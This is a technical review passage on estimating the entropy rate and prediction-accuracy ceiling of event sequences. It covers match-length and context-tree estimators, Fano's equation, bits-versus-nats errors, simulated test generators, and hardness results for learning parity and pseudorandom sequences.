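Match-length estimators, which come from Lempel–Ziv compression, measure how long a stretch of the sequence can continue before it stops repeating earlier material. They don't require choosing a context length.

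A typical run of L events has a probability of about 2^(−hL), so we expect to wait about 2^(hL) events for it to occur again. Conversely, in a record of n events, the repeats are about log₂(n)/h events long. Let Λᵢ be the length of the shortest run starting at event i that doesn't occur anywhere before event i. Then the estimate is

h ≈ n log₂(n) / Σᵢ Λᵢ

For ABABABAB, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

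| Start | Earlier events | Shortest new run | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | B | 1 |
| 3 | AB | ABA | 3 |
| 4 | ABA | BAB | 3 |
| 5 | ABAB | none before the record ends | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 6 | ABABA | none | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 7 | ABABAB | none | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 8 | ABABABA | none | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The lengths sum to 22, so the estimate is 8 × 3/22 = 1.09 bits, although the true entropy rate is 0. Two event types allow at most 1 bit, so Fano's equation has no solution for this estimate.

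From the fifth event on, everything left in the record is a repeat, so we need a convention for the length. The table uses the number of remaining events plus one, as if the next event would have been new. If we count only the remaining events, the lengths sum to 18 and the estimate is 1.33 bits. If we keep the added one but let the earlier copy overlap the run that it matches, the sum is 29 and the estimate is 0.83 bits. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring matches only in the first half of a record, so that each match has room to continue into the second half. A natural logarithm gives the estimate in nats, which would be wrong in a formula that expects bits.

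For alternating sequences, the error soon becomes small. When n is a multiple of four, the lengths, counted as in the table, sum to n(n + 3)/4, so the estimate is 4 log₂(n)/(n + 3), or roughly 4 log₂(n)/n. This gives 0.26 bits for 100 events and 0.04 bits for 1,000. But with 100 events, the Fano ceiling would still be 96%, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable.

The error shrinks quickly here because the length of the repeats grows in proportion to the length of the record. *On Match Lengths, Zero Entropy and Large Deviations* (2014) analyses how match lengths grow in other sources whose entropy rate is zero. When the entropy rate is positive, the length of the repeats grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/log n. To halve the error, we have to square the number of events, for example from a thousand to a million.

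The estimate also doesn't converge to the entropy rate for every source. *NPD Entropy* (Feutrill and Roughan, 2021) reports that Shields showed a version of the formula above works for independent events and Markov chains but not in general. Later proofs cover sources that meet Doeblin's condition, which requires that after some fixed number of steps, every event type has at least a certain minimum probability, whatever happened before. Strictly alternating sequences don't meet it. Gao and colleagues removed the condition by calculating log₂(i)/Λᵢ at each position i and averaging the results, instead of averaging the match lengths and then inverting the average. They proved that this version converges for any stationary source with finitely many event types, as long as one long sequence is representative of the source.

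Neither version was reliably better on finite records. The table gives the average errors in the simulations, as a percentage of the true entropy rate. Each sequence had a million events of two types. The sequences in the last row imitate a nerve cell that fires in bursts separated by long silences.

| Source | Plug-in, blocks of 20 | Match lengths, average then invert | Match lengths, invert then average | Context-tree weighting |
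|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | −0.1% | −14.5% | +10.0% | +0.04% |
| Chain, one event of memory | −0.8% | −10.4% | +0.7% | +0.02% |
| Chain, ten events of memory | +10.0% | −2.7% | +6.2% | +0.8% |
| Bursts and silences | +34.4% | −50.6% | +85.6% | +3.6% |

Match-length estimates can therefore be too high or too low, and errors of 10% are common even with a million events.

### An upper bound that a model beat

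Errors in the match-length estimate carry over to the Fano ceiling. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (Han, Sun and Zheng, 2018) tested this on records of car trips, in which each event is the next stretch of road. Lempel–Ziv compression gave an estimated upper limit on accuracy of about 82%, but a recurrent neural network had already reached 87.8% on the same data, so 82% could not be a real limit.

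Han and colleagues blame slow convergence. Entropy sets the minimum average length of a compressed file, so a compressor that hasn't yet learned the patterns overestimates the entropy, which makes the ceiling on prediction accuracy too low. Their data were especially difficult for this method because the average trip was only 35 road segments long, in a network with tens or hundreds of thousands of segments. They tried to reduce the error by numbering the exits at each junction, which leaves far fewer event types, and by joining many trips into one long sequence.

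The match-length formula has the same weakness on short records. If 35 events are all different, there are no repeats to measure, so every Λ is 1 and the estimate is log₂ 35 = 5.1 bits, which depends only on the length of the record. This is far too high for road trips, since a driver at a junction with three exits has at most 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the next segment. If the events were instead drawn at random from 100,000 equally likely types, the true entropy would be 16.6 bits and the estimate would be far too low.

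### Scoring a model on new data

Context-tree weighting, shown in the last column of the table above, also comes from data compression. Gao and colleagues found it to be the most accurate method overall. It uses every way of grouping histories by their most recent events, including groupings that use more events only where they help. Each grouping gives the sequence a probability, and the method takes a weighted average of these probabilities. If the average is P, the entropy estimate is −log₂(P)/n.

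For a source with limited memory, the estimate is slightly too high on average. With two event types, S different contexts and n events, the excess is at most about S log₂(n)/(2n) bits, plus a smaller term. A memory of ten events means at most 1,024 contexts, so with a million events the limit is about 0.013 bits. The measured error was 0.005 bits, but match lengths seemed to work better on short records from this chain.

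The same approach works with any model that gives probabilities, including a neural network. The estimate is the model's average log loss on data held out from training. Expected log loss is never below the true entropy given the context the model sees, so this is an upper estimate, and a better model gives a closer one.

The model has to be scored on events it wasn't trained on. Suppose a model predicts the next event from counts of what followed each context. If we score it on the record that supplied the counts, its average log loss is exactly the plug-in estimate, which is too low because the counts were fitted to those same events. If we score it on new events, the average log loss is too high instead, and a single event to which the model gave zero probability makes it infinite. A count-based model therefore needs to reserve some probability for events that aren't in its counts.

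Cross-entropy is an upper estimate of entropy, so it can give a lower bound on the best possible accuracy but not an upper bound. Zhong and colleagues measured a log loss of 3.69 bits per token on short stories, which implies that an ideal predictor would get at least 2^(−3.69) = 7.7% of tokens right. Putting 3.69 bits into Fano's equation would give a true ceiling on accuracy only if the language model's entropy estimate were exact.

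### The entropy rate of text

Text is the best-studied case because it is abundant and the models are good. Zhong and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on each of 925 stories, added up the surprise over all tokens, and plotted the total against the story's length. The slope of the line through these points is their entropy estimate. In smaller samples of other kinds of text, children's stories had lower values and modern poetry had higher ones, so English has no single entropy rate.

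They also calculated an entropy rate without using a model's predictions. They represented a text as a tree, in which the whole text splits at random into at most K parts, each part splits again, and so on down to single tokens. With K = 4, the uncertainty about where the splits fall is about 3.6 bits per token, close to the log loss. This agreement suggests that the structure of a text explains much of its entropy. But K = 4 also best fitted how another language model divided the stories into parts, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the number.

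We can't tell from a single model's log loss how much of it comes from the text and how much from the model's mistakes, so Scheibner and colleagues compared four models. With more than about 1,000 characters of context, three of them had almost identical log losses on web text, although their losses differed with fewer than 100 characters. The fourth, which the researchers had trained on far less data, had a somewhat higher log loss. Agreement between models makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one of them, but similar models trained on similar text could all miss the same patterns.

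The researchers also studied how the log loss falls as the context grows. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty comes from tokens that become almost certain, and the rest from a general decline in uncertainty about the other tokens. As a check that didn't rely on models, they counted how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance from each other. They found weak but measurable correlations between characters thousands of positions apart, so at least some long-range structure is in the text itself.

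According to Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, it is still an open question whether the entropy rate of language is above zero. The entropy of a block of m characters can be written as hm + G(m), where h is the entropy rate and G grows more slowly than m. If h is zero, all the growth comes from G, and the uncertainty per character approaches zero as the block gets longer. Even in novels of about 600,000 characters, Tanaka-Ishii could not reliably separate the two terms. Log loss with a fairly long context gives an upper estimate of about 1 bit per character for ordinary English, but the entropy rate could be much lower.

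### When the context is too short

A forecaster always has limited context, so the entropy rate may not be the most useful number. For example, a sequence might be built in groups of three events. Each group starts with two new fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. The third event is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the flips match and 1 if they differ. The forecaster doesn't know in advance where the groups begin.

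One event of context doesn't help, because any two neighbouring events are independent. With two events of context, the best guess is their exclusive-or. This guess is always right when the next event is the third in its group, which happens a third of the time, and is right half the time otherwise. Its accuracy is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. With a long enough context, we can work out where the groups begin, because a wrong grouping soon breaks the rule. We can then predict the third event in each group with certainty, but the flips are no easier to guess.

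| Context | Conditional entropy | Best possible accuracy | Fano ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Two events | 0.918 bits | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.667 bits | 66.7% | 82.6% |

An estimate based on one event of context would give an accuracy ceiling of 50%, which a forecaster that sees two events would easily beat. Context beyond two events lowers the entropy by a quarter of a bit but doesn't improve accuracy. It also makes the ceiling looser, because the uncertainty is now concentrated in two events out of three, while Fano's equation assumes that it is the same at every step. The extra context does help if the score is log loss, since the forecaster can then assign high probabilities at the right steps. For accuracy, estimating the entropy with the same context that the forecaster will have is better.

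### Error bars

An error bar on an entropy estimate usually shows how much the estimate would vary between records of the same length. Neighbouring match lengths depend on each other, because a long match starting at one event usually means a long match starting at the next. Gao and colleagues therefore resample whole blocks of match lengths instead of single values. They join randomly chosen blocks until they have a list as long as the original, recalculate the entropy, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the results was close to the actual spread between simulated sequences.

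But this spread doesn't include systematic error, which was the larger problem for every method they tested. In one test on a million independent events with a true entropy of 0.811 bits, a match-length estimate was on average 0.060 bits too low, with a standard error of 0.001 bits. An error bar of two standard errors would have ended far below the true value.

Chattopadhyay and Lipson (2014), in *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem*, designed an estimator with a guaranteed bound on its total error. It searches the record for a run of events after which the hidden state of the source is almost certain, then estimates entropy from how often each event follows that run. The error shrinks at least as fast as log n divided by the cube root of n, for any stationary source whose statistics one long record can represent. Going from a thousand to a million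 events reduces this bound fivefold, compared with a twofold reduction for match lengths.

The variation in a trained model's log loss across parts of the held-out data shows the sampling error but not the error from the model's imperfections. Comparing several models, as Scheibner and colleagues did, gives some idea of the model error. Repeating the calculation on the first half of the record is a useful check for any estimator. If the result differs clearly from the one for the full record, the estimate hasn't settled or the source has changed.

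### When the times of events matter

Many records contain the time of each event as well as its type. The times can help predict the types, since a long pause may show that a process has entered a different state. But time is continuous, so measuring it exactly would take infinitely many bits. Researchers use differential entropy instead, which replaces the sum over probabilities with an integral over a probability density. It can be negative, and it depends on the unit of time. Measuring a duration in minutes instead of seconds lowers its differential entropy by log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits without making the duration easier to predict. An entropy value that includes times therefore can't be used in Fano's equation.

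One way to estimate the entropy of a sequence of continuous values is to divide the values into bins. Feutrill and Roughan apply a match-length estimator to the binned sequence, then correct for the bin width by adding its logarithm. The result has the same strengths and weaknesses as the estimator for discrete events. They found that none of the methods they tested, including their own, worked on a source that changes over time.

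Marzen and Crutchfield (2020), in *Inference, Prediction, and Entropy-Rate Estimation of Continuous-time, Discrete-event Processes*, compared estimates with and without a model of the source. They simulated a process with two event types and four hidden states, in which durations followed one distribution in two of the states and another in the other two. The true entropy rate was 2.67 bits. The estimator without a model combined plug-in estimates for the event types with a nearest-neighbour method for the durations. Its average error was much larger than that of an estimator that used the correct four-state model, and its estimates varied more between simulations.

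The danger is choosing the wrong model. With little data, a standard selection rule chose a model with only two states. Its estimates were consistently too high but varied little, so they looked precise.

### Choosing an estimator

The Miller–Madow correction gives a rough idea of how much data the plug-in estimator needs. If any of C types can follow each context, and we want the error from small samples to be below 0.05 bits, we need about 14(C − 1) occurrences of each context. The number of possible contexts is C^k, so the requirement rises quickly:

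| Event types | Events of context | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 15,000 |
| 20 | 1 | about 5,500 |
| 20 | 2 | about 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 14 million |

Fewer events are enough if many contexts are impossible or only a few event types can follow each context. The plug-in estimator with a correction is accurate and easy to check when the record is long enough and the source has a short memory.

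In tests by Gao and colleagues, context-tree weighting is the best choice for sequences with two event types and a long or unknown memory. Match lengths are useful for a quick estimate on a long record with few event types, but with errors of 10% or more, they can't reliably rank sequences with similar entropies. This method also needs enough repeats in the record. If most match lengths are 1 or 2, there are too few, and the estimate mainly reflects the length of the record.

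When there are thousands of event types, a trained model is usually the only realistic option, because it can learn that different contexts have similar consequences instead of counting each context separately. It needs a large amount of data from the same source, often pooled from many people or cases. Entropy estimated from pooled data describes a forecaster that has learned from everyone's records, and it can be lower or higher than an estimate from one person's history. A single short record with many event types does not contain enough data for any of these methods, and business logs in which nearly every long history is unique have the same problem.

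## Simulated sequences with a known accuracy ceiling: length, event types and system size

Nobody knows the true accuracy ceiling of recorded data, so estimates of it are hard to check. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that produces the events and can calculate the ceiling from that rule. Any difference between the estimate and the calculated ceiling is an error, which we can often trace to either the entropy estimate or Fano's equation.

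### Mixing up bits and nats

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, tested the usual method on four kinds of simulated movement. An "exploration" sequence visits each of m places once, in random order, so its accuracy ceiling is 1/m if the forecaster doesn't know that places never repeat. In a random sequence, each step goes to one of the m places at random, and the ceiling is also 1/m. A periodic sequence goes round the m places in a fixed cycle, so its ceiling is 1. A mixed sequence follows the cycle with probability p and otherwise goes to a random place, which gives a ceiling of p + (1 − p)/m.

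The method estimates entropy from match lengths and puts it into Fano's equation, with the number of distinct places as C. The original description didn't give the base of the logarithm in the match-length formula, and many later researchers used the natural logarithm there, while Fano's equation was in base 2. An entropy's value in nats is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 times its value in bits, so mixing the bases makes sequences look more predictable than they are.

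In an exploration sequence nothing repeats, so every match length is 1 and the estimated entropy is simply log m. In bits, Fano's equation turns this into a ceiling of exactly 1/m. With the entropy in nats, the equation becomes

ln m = h(P) + (1 − P) log₂(m − 1)

When m is large, log₂(m − 1) is almost the same as log₂ m, and h(P), which is never more than 1, is small by comparison. So 1 − P ≈ ln m / log₂ m = ln 2, and the calculated ceiling approaches 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307 as the number of places grows. It approaches this limit slowly because log₂ m grows slowly, so h(P) remains noticeable by comparison. With 2¹⁴ = 16,384 places, the equation gives 0.375, although the true ceiling is 0.00006.

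The mistake matters less when the true ceiling is high. It raises the calculated ceiling from 90% to 94% for the chain that repeats its last event with probability 0.9. For a periodic sequence, it makes no difference in the long run because the entropy is zero in either unit.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect in phone records showing who met whom at a university in Bucharest. For the 22 participants with usable records, the average ceiling was 0.63 with mismatched logarithms and 0.39 with matching ones. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues, which shares an author with the 2018 study, has the same mismatch, with a natural logarithm in the match-length formula and base 2 in Fano's equation.

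### Why random sequences still look predictable

Matching the logarithms doesn't solve everything. The 2018 simulations still overestimated the ceiling for random sequences, and the error was larger the more random the sequence was. One of the tests used ten places and 1,024 events, and we can work out what to expect when all ten places are equally likely:

| Calculation | Entropy used | Resulting ceiling |
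|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 3.32 bits | 0.10 |
| Match lengths, base 2 | 3.01 bits | 0.34 |
| Match lengths, natural logarithm | 2.09 nats, treated as bits | 0.64 |
| Match lengths, base 2, wrong rule at the end | 1.65 bits | 0.74 |

In the second row, the entropy is only 9% too low, but the ceiling is more than three times too high. The curve in Fano's equation is flat near its maximum, where all events are equally likely, so a small drop in entropy there corresponds to a large rise in the ceiling, P. The error in P grows roughly with the square root of the error in entropy, so reducing the entropy error to a quarter only halves the error in P.

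The last row comes from a second ambiguity in the original method, which is unclear about how long a match is when everything left in the record is a repeat. Xu and colleagues recommend the number of remaining events plus one, as in the ABABABAB example. Some readers of the method might instead use n + 1, the length of the whole record plus one. In this example, that rule would give only the last two or three events a match length of 1,025, but together they would nearly double the total and so nearly halve the entropy.

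The result for the exploration sequences was correct in base 2, but partly by luck. When nothing repeats, the match-length estimate depends only on the number of events, which in this design happens to equal the number of places.

### Sequences with one, two or three events of memory

In their 2022 work linking the accuracy ceiling to the Bayes error rate, Xu and colleagues used three more generators and compared the entropy method with one that estimates that rate. The second method derives upper and lower bounds for a problem with many classes from smaller problems that each leave out one class, then takes the midpoint as its estimate.

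The first generator is the three-type chain described earlier, with repeat probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The entropy method's results changed with the length of the record and were well above the true ceiling. At 32,768 (2¹⁵) events, the Bayes-error method was consistently closer to the ceiling. But the researchers gave it exactly one previous event as input, which is all this generator uses, while the match-length method had to determine the relevant history from the data.

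The second generator has 100 event types, numbered 1 to 100. With probability q, the next number is the sum of the last two, minus 100 if the sum is above 100. Otherwise, the next number is random. After any two events, one type has probability q + (1 − q)/100 and the other 99 are equally likely. This is the case in which Fano's equation gives the true ceiling, so the overestimates Xu and colleagues found must come from the entropy estimate.

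That estimate is poor because there are 10,000 possible pairs of previous events, so even a record of 32,768 events contains each pair only about three times. For q = 0.2, the true entropy is 5.99 bits and the ceiling is 20.8%, but the expected match lengths give an entropy estimate of about 5.4 bits and a ceiling of about 32%. A forecaster who saw only one previous event would be right no more than 1% of the time, because the sum of a known number and an unknown random one is random.

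The third generator copies the last event with probability 0.1, the one before with probability 0.2 and the one before that with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it picks one of C types at random. Xu and colleagues give its ceiling as 0.3 + 0.4/C, or 0.32 for 20 types. This is too low, because some of the last three events are often the same type. For example, if only the two older events match, the next event is of their type with probability 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.52.

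Averaging over all patterns of repeats, weighted by how often they occur, gives a true ceiling of 0.41. Fano's equation with the exact entropy, 3.06 bits, gives 0.515. The error is therefore about 0.11, whereas comparing with 0.32 would give 0.195. Part of the apparent overestimation in this test was real predictability, and an estimate close to 0.32 would be too low.

### Simulated shoppers

The 2026 work on recommendation by Xu and colleagues uses generators that imitate customers choosing from a large catalogue. In Session Reset, each customer has a small set of favourite items, which is occasionally replaced with a new random set. The next item is usually a favourite and otherwise a random item from the catalogue. In Repeat Last, the customer either chooses the previous item again, with probability p, or picks at random. The researchers changed the amount of randomness to produce sequences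 with different ceilings, then measured the root-mean-square error of each estimate:

| Estimate of the ceiling | Session Reset | Repeat Last |
|---|---|---|
| Fano's equation, C = whole catalogue | 0.395 | 0.278 |
| Fano's equation, C = most types seen after any one item | 0.201 | 0.206 |
| 2^(−H), with H estimated by sample entropy | 0.078 | 0.027 |

The entropy floor, 2^(−H), is not necessarily a better guide to the ceiling than Fano's equation, even though the table seems to show that it is. In Repeat Last, one item is likely after every event and all the others are equally unlikely, so Fano's equation would give the exact ceiling if it used the true entropy. The floor would still be far too low. With 1,000 items and a ceiling of 0.5, the true entropy is 5.98 bits, which gives a floor of only 0.016.

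The good result comes from using sample entropy, which isn't an estimate of Shannon entropy. Sample entropy measures how often pairs of matching runs still match when each is extended by one event. If only identical items count as a match and the catalogue is large, nearly all matching runs in Repeat Last are overlapping parts of one long repeat. In AAA, for example, the first two events match the last two. The event after the first run is already known to be A, so the match continues if the customer chooses A once more, which has a probability of almost exactly p. Sample entropy therefore recovers the repeat probability, which is nearly the same as the ceiling. There is no reason to expect this in sequences with other kinds of pattern.

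Session Reset has a different problem. Its ceiling applies to a forecaster who can see the customer's current favourites, but a real forecaster sees only past choices. Suppose a customer has one favourite at a time, always chooses it, and changes it at one step in ten. A forecaster who could see the favourite would always be right, while one who saw only past choices would miss nearly every change and be right about 90% of the time. An estimate based on past choices could therefore be correct and still count as an error when compared with the ceiling.

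The third generator, Context Switch, tests the effect of catalogue size. Each customer moves between five contexts, such as shopping for work or for a holiday, and each context has five preferred items. As the catalogue grows, the researchers adjust the noise to keep the ceiling fixed. This ceiling is 0.10 in the text but 0.15 in the figure caption. The stated settings allow either value, since about half of the choices would be random noise at 0.10 and a quarter at 0.15. The Fano estimates rose with catalogue size, while the estimate from sample entropy stayed roughly constant and below the ceiling.

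With a ceiling of 0.10, the exact values for a forecaster who knows the current context are:

| Items in catalogue | Entropy | Entropy floor | Fano ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.45 bits | 0.023 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 7.14 bits | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.80 bits | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.13 bits | 0.0002 | 0.44 |

As the catalogue grows, the Fano ceiling rises towards 0.5, the combined probability of the five preferred items, even with perfect entropy values. The true entropy floor falls a hundredfold because the random choices become harder to identify. The stability in the experiment came from sample entropy, not from the formula 2^(−H).

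Short records make the drift worse. Each simulated customer made only 200 choices. If all 200 were different, the match-length estimate would be log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, whatever the size of the catalogue. Fano's equation would then give an accuracy ceiling of 50% with 10,000 items and 66% with a million.

### What "system size" can mean

"System size" can mean the number of event types (the catalogue size), the number of interacting people or parts, or the number of hidden states. Each affects entropy differently.

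The number of event types sets the maximum entropy and also affects how much data a learner needs. According to *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024), if the next event depends on the last d events, the unavoidable extra log loss from learning the probabilities grows in proportion to

(Cᵈ/n) log(n/Cᵈ)

where n is the length of the record. This is for the hardest source of that kind. With two events of memory, doubling the number of types means that a learner needs four times as many events to keep the same guarantee.

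Hidden states are conditions of the source that affect the events but don't appear in the record, such as the current context of a simulated shopper. A source can have thousands of hidden states and only two event types. More hidden states don't necessarily mean higher entropy, since a source could move through all of them in a fixed cycle. But they allow the past to carry more information about the future, up to log₂ S bits for S hidden states. If we see only the last k events, our extra uncertainty about the next one is at most log₂(S)/(k + 1) bits. For 1,024 hidden states and 99 events of history, that is 0.1 bits. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that for some sources, the history needed grows in proportion to log S divided by the permitted error.

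Hidden states also make the true entropy harder to calculate. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) explains that there is generally no finite formula, because the best forecaster may have to distinguish infinitely many histories. It develops a numerical method instead. *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024) replies that the forward algorithm, a standard method, is already sufficient. This algorithm updates the probability of each hidden state after every event and uses these to calculate the probabilities for the next event. Averaging the surprise over a long simulation gives the entropy rate, and averaging the probability of the likeliest next event gives the accuracy ceiling. The same approach would give Session Reset a ceiling for forecasters who see only past choices.

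A simulation has to vary the number of hidden states and the number of event types separately to show which one matters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) mostly uses sources with 4 hidden states, but it also tests sources with 12, which have 3, 6, 12 or 24 event types. For each number of event types, there are three levels of randomness in how the hidden state changes and three in which event each state produces.

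### Entropy in records of who contacts whom

The size of a group of people affects entropy through the number of possible contacts. Kulisiewicz, Kazienko and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Measures of Human Communication Dynamics*, studied four records in which each event is a contact from one person to another. They calculated separate entropies for who starts the contact, the pair of people, and two consecutive pairs.

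For N people, the maximum entropy is log₂ N for the sender, log₂[N(N − 1)] for the pair, and twice the pair value for the succession. Doubling the number of people raises these maximums by about 1, 2 and 4 bits. Kulisiewicz and colleagues divide each entropy by its maximum to put groups of different sizes on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The number of events sets another limit. A record of M events contains only M − 1 successions, so its succession entropy cannot be higher than log₂(M − 1):

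| Record | People | Events | Maximum pair entropy | Maximum succession entropy | Limit from number of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | 75 | 32,424 | 12.4 bits | 24.9 bits | 15.0 bits |
| Conference | 113 | 20,818 | 13.6 bits | 27.3 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Company email | 167 | 82,927 | 14.8 bits | 29.5 bits | 16.3 bits |
| Student texts | 212 | 28,520 | 15.4 bits | 30.9 bits | 14.8 bits |

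Even if every contact were completely random, the normalised succession entropy could not exceed 0.48 for the student texts and 0.60 for the hospital. We could therefore infer little about regularity from a value of 0.5.

Subtracting the pair entropy from the succession entropy gives the conditional entropy with one event of history, which measures how hard the next contact is to predict. In a random sequence the size of the conference record, the pair entropy would be estimated at about 13.1 bits and the succession entropy at no more than 14.3. The difference would be at most about 1.2 bits, although the true value is 13.6. With a difference of 1.2 bits, Fano's equation would give an accuracy ceiling of 94% for contacts that nobody could predict.

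Kulisiewicz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each record with 100 random sequences that have the same people, number of events and timestamps. The entropy of the real records was always lower, and it levelled off earlier as the record grew. This is good evidence that the contacts aren't random. But the researchers express the difference in standard deviations, which measures how confidently we can rule out chance, not how accurate a forecast could be.

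They also found that pair entropy generally fell from one period to the next, for example over the students' six semesters, and suggest that people settle into smaller circles as they get to know each other. But these comparisons used raw entropy, and the number of people varied between periods, especially in the student and hospital records. If a quarter of the people left and the rest contacted each other at random, pair entropy would fall by about 0.8 bits without anyone becoming more selective.

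### Comparing systems of different size

Raw entropy alone doesn't show which of two systems is more regular, because its maximum depends on the number of event types, C. Three bits is complete randomness for eight event types, but less than a third of the maximum for 1,024. Dividing by log₂ C corrects for this. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result by using C as the base of the logarithm, so that a completely random sequence always has an entropy of 1.

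Another option is to subtract the entropy from its maximum, which *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) uses as its definition of predictability. The two methods can give different answers. For example, a source with two event types and 0.5 bits of entropy and a source with 1,024 types and 5 bits both have half their maximum entropy, but the first is 0.5 bits below its maximum and the second is 5 bits below.

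Neither method makes accuracies comparable. Take Repeat Last sequences with different numbers of event types, and set the repeat probability so that the entropy is always half of its maximum:

| Event types | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.66 bits | 0.5 | 74% |
| 1,024 | 5 bits | 0.5 | 60% |

Normalised entropy also depends on which event types we count. A customer who chooses between two products by tossing a coin has a normalised entropy of 1 if C is 2, but only 0.1 if C is the shop's whole catalogue of 1,024 products, even though the customer is equally unpredictable in both cases. Dividing by log₂ C also doesn't correct the errors that come from short records, as the contact data show.

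A fairer comparison uses records of equal length and reports the range of possible accuracies for each system, calculated with that system's value of C. Random sequences with the same length and event types show how much of the apparent regularity comes from too few events.

### What the generators leave out

All of these generators follow fixed rules, usually with a few probabilities and a memory of at most three events. The rules behind real records often change. When they do, a method that works on these simulations may fail, and the tests can't measure how badly.

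When the simulated customers don't follow the rule, they also choose every item with equal probability. Real choices have a long tail, which makes Fano's equation looser. Repeat Last and the 100-type generator match the equation's assumptions exactly, so they test the entropy estimate but not how loose the equation is.

Adding a known amount of randomness to a real record gives a test sequence closer to real data than a fully simulated one. *BER-PEF* replaces a share ρ of the events to be predicted with random ones, so no forecaster can be right more than 1 − ρ(1 − 1/C) of the time, where C is the number of possible events. For records from New York with 497 places, randomising half of the events limits accuracy to 50.1%. The true ceiling may be lower, because nobody knows how predictable the original events were.

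In tests on records from New York and Tokyo, the match-length estimate followed changes in difficulty well, with a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of the best of three trained models as the randomness varied. But the estimate differed from that accuracy by 0.44 on average. Part of this difference may be because the models fell short of the true ceiling. That can't explain all of it, because the estimate was also about 0.1 outside the range the researchers considered possible, averaged over the noise levels.

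## Experiments that train models on rule-generated sequences

A known accuracy ceiling also lets us test trained models. If a model scores well below the ceiling, the shortfall comes from the model or its training, not the data. The clearest tests use sequences that follow a fixed rule with no randomness. All of these sequences have an entropy rate of 0 and an accuracy ceiling of 100%, but models learn some of them almost perfectly and make no progress on others.

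### Fully determined sequences that are hard to learn

One example is parity, the odd-or-even rule from Peters and colleagues' tests. Suppose the next event in a sequence of 0s and 1s is 1 if a hidden set of positions among the last 100 events contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The first 100 events determine all the rest, so the entropy rate is 0.

Trial and error doesn't work for this rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets, and a forecaster whose set has even one wrong position is typically right only half the time, no better than random guessing. Neural networks learn through many small changes that each reduce the loss a little, and here such changes barely help until most of the set is right.

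Algebra works much better, because each event gives one equation about which positions belong to the set, and 100 independent equations identify all of them. Someone who suspected a parity rule could therefore solve it after about 200 events. But the method has to store those equations, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Raz proved that, when the examples are random, a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of positions needs exponentially many examples.

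A little noise also makes the algebra fail. Suppose each event follows the rule with probability 0.9. The entropy rate is then 0.469 bits and the highest possible accuracy is 90%, the same as for the chain that repeats its last event with probability 0.9. A few dozen events are enough to learn that chain. For the noisy parity, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is about 1 in 38,000, so a computer could still find a correct set by trying many batches. With 1,000 positions, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Researchers know of no efficient method for this problem and generally believe that none exists.

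A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence by a fixed calculation. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a billion, the entropy of the whole output is at most 256 bits, or about 0.00000026 bits per event. A forecaster with unlimited computing time could try every seed, find the one that matches the first few hundred events, and predict the rest perfectly. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient program can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. This guarantee, like modern cryptography, depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse.

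### Short windows work on average but can need enormous amounts of data

In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant showed that for a source with S hidden states, a forecaster using only the last log₂(S)/ε events can get its average log loss within ε bits of the best possible, even if some patterns span much longer stretches. They also worked out how much data a forecaster needs to use such a window.

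A short window is enough because, when it leads to a poor prediction, the next event must provide information about the older past that later predictions can use. The past holds only a limited amount of information about the future, so poor predictions soon stop. One of the paper's examples is a source that repeats a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s. If that sequence is a million random bits long, the last 20 to 40 bits are usually enough to show where in the cycle we are.

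The window is short, but counting what follows each possible window can take a huge amount of data. With C event types, the length of record needed grows as

C^(log S / ε)

up to a constant in the exponent. In the earlier example with 1,024 hidden states and an error of 0.1 bits, the window has about 100 events, so with 10 event types there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible windows. A source of this kind has only about a million parameters, so a learner with unlimited computing time would need far less data.

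Sharan and colleagues also proved that, for some sources, no efficient method does much better than counting. The proof assumes it is hard to certify that no solution to a random logic puzzle satisfies many more of the puzzle's conditions than chance would. This result applies when there are many event types; a similar but slightly weaker result for few event types assumes that the noisy parity problem is hard. Both results concern specially constructed sources, so a typical shop or invoice process could be much easier to predict.

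A small increase in log loss can also accompany a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the next event is A with probability 0.68 and B with probability 0.32, but the model gives B a probability slightly above 0.5. Its expected log loss is only about 0.1 bits above the entropy, yet it predicts B and is right 32% of the time instead of 68%.

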